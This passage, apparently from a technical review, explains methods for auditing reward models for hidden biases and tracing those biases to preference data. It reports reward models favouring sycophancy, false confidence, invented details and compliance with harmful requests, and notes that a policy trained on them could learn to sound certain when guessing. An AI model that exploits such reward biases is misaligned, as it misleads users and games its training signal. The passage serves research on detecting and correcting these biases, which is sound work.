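Their remedy is to rewrite twice. The first rewrite removes the feature, the second puts it back, and the auditor compares the two rewrites with each other, ignoring the original. Both have passed through the language model, so both have lost their typos. For an answer that originally has the feature, the estimate is

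R(second rewrite, feature restored) − R(first rewrite, feature removed).

For an answer that originally lacks it, the order is reversed: the first rewrite adds the feature and the second removes it.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with a feature that should have no effect on the score: whether the review starts with a vowel. They deliberately put typos into the reviews that did. One review received these scores:

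| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | In about 30% of words | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0, which is correct. As the researchers increased the share of misspelled words across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

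Rewriting itself also affects the score. The original and the second rewrite both start with a vowel, yet their scores differ by 2.0 points. An auditor can run the same check on any feature, and a large gap suggests that single rewrites will give a misleading picture of the feature's effect.

The correction works only if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on whether the feature is present. The first condition fails if, for example, the language model adds an exclamation mark whenever it makes an answer warmer and deletes it whenever it makes an answer cooler. Rewriting twice then does not cancel the exclamation mark's effect on the score, and that effect is counted as part of the effect of warmth. Reading a sample of the rewrites is the best protection against this.

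Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found that length, complexity and helpfulness had much smaller effects than a simple comparison of answers with and without each feature had suggested. They conclude that the models' "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of that comparison. One of the models was built to fix several biases in another, FsfairX, including its preference for length. The improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

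The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60. At that rate, even the 4,900 pairs needed to detect an effect of 0.04 would cost about $12, although longer answers would cost more.

### Training a model to propose explanations

A counterfactual test needs a feature to test. RewardExplainer, the method of He and colleagues, trains a small language model to suggest features by giving it feedback from the reward model. It works in five steps:

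1. GPT-4o reads 4,825 pairs of answers that the reward model has scored and suggests why one scored higher. The small model, called the explainer, learns to imitate these suggestions.
2. The explainer writes several sets of suggestions for each of 4,000 pairs. Each suggestion names one behaviour, such as answering the question directly before giving context.
3. A language model checks that the higher-scoring answer shows the behaviour more clearly than the other, and marks the relevant phrases.
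4. Another language model carries out the two-way test described earlier, adding the behaviour to one answer and removing it from the other. A suggestion passes if both scores move as expected.
5. DPO trains the explainer to prefer the suggestions that passed both tests to an equal number that did not.

In one example, the user asked why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct reply to the end of the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

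To evaluate the explainer, He and colleagues collected three suggestions for each of 300 new pairs. The table gives the share of suggestions that passed both tests, with Qwen3-4B as the explainer.

| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (8 billion parameters) | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7 billion parameters) | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
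| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

The feedback clearly helps, but more than half of the explanations still failed. Some of the successes are probably luck, because even a rise of 0.01 points counts as a pass. An edit that moved the score up or down at random would pass each test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time.

The explanations sound more convincing than these results justify. A judge shown a suggestion from the trained explainer could tell 91.6% of the time which answer the reward model FsfairX had preferred. Many suggestions therefore describe a real difference between the two answers, but changing that difference doesn't reliably change the score.

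He and colleagues compare each rewrite with the original answer, without the double-rewrite correction. If the rewriter also polishes the text, a suggestion passes the adding test more easily but the removing test less easily. Requiring both therefore gives some protection, but not when an edit changes something else important. In another example, the suggested behaviour was to ask which type of wave the user meant. The rewriter replaced an odd remark about waves on the moon in the weaker answer with this question, and the score rose by 2.5 points. Losing the remark could explain part of that rise, since removing the question from the stronger answer lowered its score by only 0.3.

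### Six suspects in RM-Mistral-7B

To look for biases, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs and kept a suggestion only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human annotators. GPT-5.5 then grouped the suggestions, which produced six suspect mechanisms for RM-Mistral-7B. The paper illustrates them by editing the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Mechanism | What the edited sentence does |
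|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same estimate in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Uses more formal words, such as "anticipate" |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats the background that the user supplied |
| Scope broadening | Mentions related measures that the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of 80–90% |

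All six can make an answer seem more expert or thorough without improving it. They are leads rather than established biases, because they come from so few pairs and the paper gives no average effect for any of them. A broader summary of the same reward model's preferences, based on 100 pairs, says it prefers answers that avoid digression and also answers that expand beyond the question. These preferences seem to conflict, but they could both be true for different prompts, which is a reason to test each mechanism on several kinds of request.

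He and colleagues then tried to remove the biases from three reward models. They took human preference data and inserted a suspect mechanism into the rejected answer, so that the reward model had to learn to prefer the better answer despite the mechanism. They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. For comparison, they trained each reward model on the same total amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general accuracy.

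| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
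| | Targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

RM-Mistral-7B gained 8.5 points on RewardHackBench, but 6.0 of those came from ordinary data alone. The targeted data made a bigger difference on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary data accounted for only 1.1 of the 5.5 points gained. General accuracy fell by 1.3 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Skywork-V2, but rose for FsfairX. Skywork-V2 had fewer problems to begin with and gained little, and its score on RewardHackBench's sycophancy items fell from 79.5 to 77.1.

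### Letting language models search for biases

RewardExplainer explains particular pairs of answers, while *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for general biases. The paper counts a feature as a bias if it raises the reward on average but an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it. The second condition rules out features that make answers better.

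The search covers one topic at a time, such as requests for a how-to guide. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and suggests features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, because mentioning them might lead it to repeat biases it had read about. The researchers test each suggested feature on counterfactual pairs and keep the most promising. Another language model then writes variations on these, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the researchers test the remaining features on new prompts with three different rewriting models, so that one rewriter's quirks are less likely to produce a false finding.

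Each pair consists of two rewrites of the same answer, one with the feature and one without. Like the double rewrite, this cancels some of the unintended polish. It may not cancel all of it, because an answer that already lacks the feature may barely change when it is rewritten to remove the feature.

The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. Seven of the 20 topics yielded a total of 17 candidates, and 10 of these held up on a final set of unseen prompts. The strangest finding came from questions about the assistant's political opinions, where the reward model preferred answers with three spaces between words. The search reached it in four steps:

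| Candidate | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first idea was that typos raise the reward, but they lowered it. The idea came from a typo that happened to be in one of the sampled answers, and variations on it led to the bias toward triple spaces. Someone listing likely biases would hardly have thought of this one. But it probably matters little in training, because a policy is unlikely ever to write them.

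Another finding is more worrying because language models already do what the reward model favors. For questions about invented but plausible events, the search identified quoting a named official without a source as a promising candidate. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they had the rewriters add specific false details about the event. The reward rose by an average of 2.52 points, although the judge preferred the embellished version only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.52 means the answer with false details would win about 93% of comparisons. The search had found only a special case of the problem, so an auditor should check whether a more general description fits each result.

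Testing topics separately can reveal preferences that an average over all prompts would hide. On 512 varied prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that the same reward model favoured. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

If the judge shares a bias with the reward model, such as a preference for confident wording, the search will treat the feature as an improvement and discard it, so it will miss the bias. An auditor can reduce this risk by using judges from several developers or by asking people to review candidates that both models score highly.

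### Scoring every token

A search led by a language model can find only what that model suggests. Token search avoids this limit by scoring every token in the reward model's vocabulary as the reply to a question that calls for a one-word answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten open reward models with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

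The rankings differed widely, even between reward models from the same developer. The ten included three Skywork models that ranked third, fifth and tenth on RewardBench in January 2025. Reward models with good benchmark results can therefore have very different preferences about what is great or terrible. The published lists of best and worst tokens contain slurs, which an auditor would probably never include in a hand-written test.

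Part of the difference may come from the language models that developers build reward models from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used word lists from psychology to compare ten leading open reward models and found significant differences along several dimensions of human value. They trace such biases to pretraining, when a language model first learns from large amounts of text. If they are right, correcting the preference data won't remove every hidden objective.

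Token search can test every possible answer only when answers are very short. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a reward model can score every one-token answer quickly, but there are more than 16 billion two-token answers. The method can show that a reward model ranks one word above another as a reply to a given question, but it can't detect a preference for flattery, padding or vague refusals, which take whole sentences to express.

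### Five biases in five reward models

The remaining tests start from a list of suspected biases. *One Bias After Another* measured five biases in five reward models, four of them recent and strong. The fifth, built on DeBERTa, is older and scores little better than chance on RewardBench 2.

For length, the researchers used the mathematics test described earlier, in which the correct answer is either concise or verbose. For overconfidence, they put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer. For answer order, they listed the options in the question and moved the correct one from first to last. For sycophancy, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward model otherwise got right.

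Style has to be measured less directly. For each of ten language models, the researchers calculated how much more probability it assigned to a text than the others typically did. They then correlated this measure with the reward. A positive correlation with Qwen's measure, for example, means that the reward model tends to give higher scores to text that resembles Qwen's writing.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is verbose | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer sounds unsure | Gap between first and last place (mathematics) | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Strongest style correlation |
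|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | 9.4 points | 37.2 points | 63.3% | −0.23 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | 30.6 | 4.4 | 43.1% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | 23.7% | 0.24 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 58.3% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | 27.1 | 24.3 | 30.8% | 0.25 |

All four recent models penalise verbosity, perhaps because their developers worked to remove the opposite bias. They also heavily penalise expressions of doubt. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored an unsure wrong answer above a confident wrong one only 0.7% of the time. Training on such a reward could teach a policy to sound certain when it is guessing.

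The sycophancy results are hard to attribute to ignorance, because each reward model had shown that it could identify the right answer. Even the best, Skywork-Qwen-8B, switched to the user's wrong answer nearly a quarter of the time. The style correlations are weaker evidence. Their average size across the ten language models was only about 0.1, and they don't establish that style affects the score. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's writing, but that may be because its writing is good.

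The length result also has a weakness. A language model produced the verbose answers by rewriting correct ones, and the experiment didn't include a second rewrite. Some of the penalty could therefore come from mistakes or awkward phrasing that the rewriting introduced.

### Removing a bias from the activations

*One Bias After Another* also tests a repair that requires no retraining. Just before it computes a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over examples with a feature, such as verbose answers, and subtract the average over examples without it. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that roughly represents the feature, and finding it this way is called a *difference-of-means probe*. The repair then removes whatever part of h lies along that direction:

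h_new = h − α (p · h) p.

The researchers usually set α, the strength of the edit, to 1, which completely removes the part of h along p. If the score is a weighted sum w · h, as is usual, where w is the reward model's final weights, the full edit changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p). The edit therefore has no effect on the score if w · p is zero. An auditor can also get the same scores by changing the weights once, from w to w − (w · p) p.

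The edit worked well for length and expressions of doubt, and less consistently for answer order.

| Reward model | Verbose-answer effect, before and after | Loss from sounding unsure, before and after | First–last gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 37.2 → 8.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 4.4 → 2.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 2.5 |
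| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 18.2 → 16.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 24.3 → 19.1 |

The edits barely reduced general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the five reward models averaged 70.1% before the edits and 69.3% with the length, order and doubt edits combined. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest drop, at 1.9 points.

The edit can also remove useful information. On mathematics questions where Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the correct answer first, it preferred the direct version to the unsure one every time before the edit but only 59.9% of the time after it, although a direct answer is better when it is right. A related test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured whether the reward model preferred high confidence on the questions it could answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the full edit raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39.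 For Skywork-Llama-8B, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while an edit at half strength left it unchanged. An auditor therefore has to tune the edit's strength for each reward model.

Removing the length direction may change little in practice. The researchers had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to math problems that they had not used to find the direction. The choices were correct 62.1% of the time before the edit and 62.8% after. Nearly all the improvement came from DeBERTa, and the other four models' accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

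The edit did not cleanly remove sycophancy. On one set of questions, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut the share of the model's errors that correct suggestions fixed from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The reward models seem to represent agreement with the user in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong, so removing agreement with wrong suggestions also removes agreement with correct ones.

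The paper also classes style as resistant, but its evidence is less clear. Simple classifiers trained on the activations could distinguish the style categories with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.85. Removing a single direction lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.62, much as it did for length. A direct test would be to remove that direction and check whether the correlation between style and reward disappears.

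### Sparse autoencoders inside reward models

A difference-of-means probe only finds a feature for which the auditor has examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no such examples, so it might uncover something unexpected. It learns to rebuild the activations h from a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here f lists how active each feature is, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

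loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …).

A larger λ means fewer active features. A person or a language model names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

In a reward model, the features lead directly to the score. If the score is w · h plus a constant, and dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction, then

score ≈ constant + f₁ (w · d₁) + f₂ (w · d₂) + …

If a feature that responds to apologies has an activity of 3 in an answer, and its w · d is 0.2, the apology adds about 0.6 points to the score. An auditor could list every feature with a large positive contribution and look for ones unrelated to quality.

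The sum leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which may also affect the score. A feature's name may also be wrong. For example, a feature that seems to represent apologies might respond to polite openings instead. This can be tested with a counterfactual pair, two answers that are identical except that one has an apology added after the opening.

The LessWrong post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* is cautious about the method. In the discussion, its author was doubtful about using the current version to find spurious features across a large dataset, because it had not found all the features that affect the reward. The discussion also raises the question of whether the method works better than just looking at what the reward model likes. The author preferred to use it more narrowly, to find which features explain the difference between two particular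 answers.

For features that an auditor can already name, simpler probes often do as well as sparse autoencoders or better. *One Bias After Another* uses difference-of-means probes because they were the strongest at detecting concepts in AxBench, a benchmark of such methods in language models. The AxBench paper's title includes the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". This matters less for discovery, because a probe can't suggest a concept that nobody has thought of. An auditor can reasonably use a sparse autoencoder, if one is available, to suggest concepts and then test them with counterfactual pairs.

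### Choosing a test

The choice of test depends first on whether the auditor has the reward model's weights or only its scores. Tests that use only scores also work on an LLM judge behind a commercial interface, but they will miss small effects if the judge scores in whole numbers from 1 to 10.

| Test | Access | Main cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs with double rewrites | Scores | About a quarter of a cent per short text with GPT-4o | Measuring the effect of a suspected feature |
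| Token search | Scores | One score per token in the vocabulary | Finding crude preferences about words and groups |
| Language-model search | Scores | Rewriting many answers for every candidate, over several rounds | Finding unexpected biases on a chosen topic |
| RewardExplainer | Scores and many answer pairs | About 3.5 hours on one A100 GPU, plus tens of thousands of rewrites | Explaining many individual scores |
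| Difference-of-means probe | Weights | A few hundred labelled examples per feature | Removing a simple bias that the auditor has already measured |
| Sparse autoencoder | Weights | Training on a large set of activations and naming the features | Generating ideas that other tests can check |

An auditor who has a small budget and can see only the reward model's scores could start with counterfactual pairs that vary length, expressions of doubt, agreement with the user and compliance with harmful requests. A language-model search is most worthwhile on topics where a mistake would do the most harm. RewardExplainer makes sense mainly for a developer that expects to examine the same reward model many times, because most of the work comes before the first explanation.

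After any repair, the auditor should repeat every test, including those the reward model passed before. The recent models that penalise verbosity show how easily a correction can overshoot, and *One Bias After Another* warns that correcting a single feature can redirect a bias instead of removing it.

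## Tracing an objective to the preference data

A counterfactual test can show that a reward model favours jargon, but the right fix depends on where that bias came from. If annotators like jargon, the developer may have to overrule their choices. If jargon happened to appear in the better answers, collecting new answers would help more. If the underlying language model favoured jargon before it was trained on any preference data, correcting the labels might not help much.

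### Four possible sources

To create preference data, someone writes a prompt, one or more models produce answers, and an annotator follows instructions to choose between them. A developer then trains a reward model on the choices, usually starting from an existing language model. A hidden objective can come from the annotators' tastes, their instructions, accidental correlations in the answers, or the earlier training of the reward model or LLM judge.

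| Source | Example | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' tastes | People find lists easier to read | Show people counterfactual pairs that differ only in the feature | They still choose the version with the feature |
| Annotators' instructions | Annotators who judge only helpfulness choose answers that help with a crime | Give the same pairs to similar annotators with different instructions | The preference changes |
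| Accidental correlations in the answers | The model that writes the best answers also uses the most jargon | Produce new answers in which jargon and quality are unrelated, and collect new choices | The preference disappears |
| Earlier training of the reward model or judge | The base model already ranks some values above others | Train on the same data from different base models | The preference depends on the base model |

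Each test changes one step and keeps the others fixed, which existing datasets rarely allow. The permissiveness that Obj-Disco found in the helpfulness reward model seems to come from the instructions given to crowdworkers, because they judged harm only in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. But the two parts also used different prompts. To isolate the effect of the instructions, someone would have to collect judgments of the same pairs of answers under both sets of instructions.

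### Describing a dataset in words

An auditor who suspects the data first needs to know what they contain. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset without a list of suspected features. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers. The researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that answer A shows the feature more strongly, and a negative value means that answer B does.
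2. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes what separates the answers. A smaller model uses the description to label 300 other pairs. If its labels don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers discard the description.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature is related to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

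Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of similar length.

The first two steps find what Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*, the differences between answers on which a dataset could reveal a preference. If both answers to every prompt are equally formal, a reward model can't learn anything about formality from the labels. These two steps don't use the annotators' choices, so a developer can run them on sampled answers before paying anyone to label them. The third step uses the choices to find *expressed preferences*, the features that predict which answer people chose.

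On average across seven datasets, about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed the test in the second step, and the mean correlation between labels and feature values was 0.33. The features predicted people's choices with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. They therefore captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance, and a hidden objective could lie in the remaining third. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

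One check used the explanations that some annotators had written for their choices. These explanations had not been used in the method. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while in 33.3% it matched at least one of four inactive features.

### How datasets differ

The results include these features from five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs |
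|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helps with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
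| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

PRISM and Community Alignment show that what a reward model can learn depends on how the sampled answers differ. Both gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice. A reward model trained on PRISM could learn a lot about refusals but little about the topics that distinguish answers in Community Alignment.

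Annotators' apparent dislike of responses that mention sustainability is probably an accidental correlation. Indifference to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what users had asked, so annotators may have disliked the irrelevant material. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to questions about it. Collecting new preferences on prompts where sustainability is relevant would show whether annotators actually dislike it.

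HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. A preference for direct answers is reasonable when the model knows the answer, but a reward model may learn from it to penalise every expression of doubt. The recent reward models in *One Bias After Another* penalise doubt heavily, although nobody has traced that bias to HH-RLHF.

Some datasets contradict each other. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, but lower it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix datasets, and a mixture could cancel out such preferences or mostly reflect those of the larger dataset.

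The most serious conflict is over refusals. In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. On LMArena, refusing had the largest effect of any feature, and it made voters less likely to choose an answer. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other model's answer, which was often unsafe. Voters also preferred answers with sexual content. This preference remained after the researchers removed every pair containing a refusal, so it is not just a side effect of disliking refusals.

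Taste is a plausible explanation, since LMArena's voters mostly judge answers to their own requests. But HH-RLHF had both different annotators and different instructions, so comparing the datasets doesn't separate their effects.

### Compressing choices into principles

*Constitutional AI* gives a language model written principles and asks it to judge answers by them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They search for a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct the annotators' choices:

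1. A language model reads each pair with the recorded choice and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The researchers group similar principles by their embeddings.
3. They keep one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs, choosing an answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The researchers keep the principles with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect choices.

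Researchers test the principles by giving them to a language model and counting how often it agrees with the annotators on new pairs. High agreement can be misleading, because the model may agree with the annotators even without the principles. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with people about equally often with and without them.

Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as preferred. Without principles, GPT-4o's choices matched only 27% of the reversed labels. With principles derived from 65 reversed pairs, they matched 66%. The method must have extracted information from the labels, since GPT-4o's choices without the principles mostly went the other way. GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, did no better than chance with the same principles. An auditor who used it as the judge could have wrongly concluded that the principles were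 bad.

The filtering may also remove the principles a safety auditor is looking for. By default, the method discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, the feature for helping with violent or illegal requests occurred in 9%. An auditor should lower this threshold, even if the list of principles becomes less tidy.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features from their method and ten principles from the other for each dataset. In separate regressions, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles did not capture LMArena's preference for unsafe answers. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, each method had eight significant predictors, and when the researchers put both sets into one regression, eight principles remained significant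 but only four features did. The principles tend to be broader, so an auditor could reasonably use both methods.

### Relabelling the votes

Finding a preference in the data doesn't prove that a reward model will learn it. Movva and colleagues tested this for refusals by training 3-billion-parameter Llama reward models on LMArena votes. The model trained on the original votes learned to prefer answers that complied, and it scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%.

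They then reversed the choices in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. After 1,000 reversals, the safety score was 46.2%, and performance on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the original model's margin of error. The votes came from two releases with about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small part of the data had a large effect.

The researchers changed only the labels, so this is good evidence that the labels caused much of the problem. But the repair is far from complete, since leading reward models score at least 88% on the same test. Because that test mostly rewards refusal, a developer should also read a sample of the reversed votes and check that the new model hasn't started to prefer refusals of harmless requests.

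Reversing these votes also changed the site's leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A developer who uses the leaderboard to choose between models can therefore favour permissive ones without training on the votes.

### Finding the responsible comparisons

Movva and colleagues first named a feature, then used it to choose which votes to reverse. *Influence functions* start instead from individual comparisons and estimate, without retraining, how removing or reversing one would change a trained model.

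Suppose an auditor has a counterfactual pair, and the reward model scores the version with jargon higher by a gap g. Let dᵢ be the gap between the chosen and rejected answers in training comparison i, and N the number of comparisons. If training has reached the minimum of its average loss, then to a first approximation

change in g if comparison i is reversed ≈ −(1/N) ∇g · H⁻¹ ∇dᵢ.

The gradient ∇g shows how g responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and ∇dᵢ does the same for the training gap. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises with each change. A comparison matters most if the parameter changes that widen its gap also widen the gap for jargon.

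Removing a comparison has 1 − σ(dᵢ) times the effect of reversing its label. If the reward model is undecided about a comparison, reversing the label has twice the effect of removing the comparison. If the model predicts the recorded choice with 90% confidence, reversing has ten times the effect. Reversing labels can therefore work where removing the same comparisons would hardly help.

The formula is easy to check on a reward model whose only input is which answer is longer. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 557 of 1,000 comparisons, which gives length a reward of 0.229. The formula predicts that reversing one of those 557 choices lowers this reward by 0.00405, and retraining on the changed data lowers it by the same amount, to 0.225. After 57 reversals the choices are evenly split, and the reward for length is zero.

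Real reward models have billions of parameters, so H is far too large to compute exactly, and training often stops before the minimum. The ranking therefore only suggests which comparisons to check, and it doesn't show what the top ones have in common. An auditor still has to read them, then reverse or remove them and retrain. The LMArena votes would make a good test case. If an auditor ranked them by influence on the gap between a refusal and a harmful answer, the pairs that Movva and colleagues reversed should appear near the top.

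### When a reward model exaggerates its data

A reward model can also favour a feature much more than its training data justifies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data respond to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the study created 100 counterfactual pairs by rewriting answers twice, as Reber and colleagues recommend, and three people judged each pair.

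They also examined 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time.

The preferences for lists and jargon seem to have different sources. People liked lists more in the counterfactual pairs than in the training data, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs. This suggests that the preference for lists reflects people's taste. People liked jargon less once the researchers had isolated it, and the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. Jargon had probably appeared in answers that people chose for other reasons. However, the test pairs and the training data were judged by different people, which could explain part of the difference.

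Across all five features, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices on the counterfactual pairs and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. On average, the reward models gave higher scores to responses with features that people slightly disliked, and their choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

For sycophancy, by contrast, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. Three commercial language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it around 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing human annotators with an LLM judge could therefore make the preference data more sycophantic.

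To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training comparisons in which neither answer showed a given feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, then trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Jargon, for example, now appeared in rejected answers, so it no longer predicted which answer was chosen. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the repair penalised features that the models had not overvalued. With only 100 pairs per feature, the changes for length, lists and sycophancy could also be due to chance. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

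A developer should therefore compare a reward model's preferences with people's before training it to stop favoring a feature. Even if that training works, it doesn't show that the original data caused the bias, because it could equally suppress a preference that came from the base model. A better test is to rebalance the original data and train again from the start. When Singhal and colleagues did this for length, the bias nearly disappeared on two datasets but remained on RLCD.

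The repair could also make the reward model more permissive while it reduces the model's preference for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) to keep the training data varied, and those comparisons may include votes against refusals. An average benchmark score might not show this change, so the developer should test refusals again.

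### The same reward model on different prompts

An objective can also change with the prompts, even when the labels and the reward model stay the same. Chen and colleagues used Obj-Disco with the DeBERTaV3 reward model on two sets of prompts. On HH-RLHF dialogues, the objectives included reducing explicit and inappropriate content. On TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts to summarise, they included conciseness.

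The recorded choices in HH-RLHF and TL;DR can't explain the difference, because GRPO takes only the prompts from a dataset and the reward model's weights stay fixed. Answers to a summary request differ in conciseness, while answers to a provocative conversation differ in how explicit they are, so the same reward model can reward different traits.

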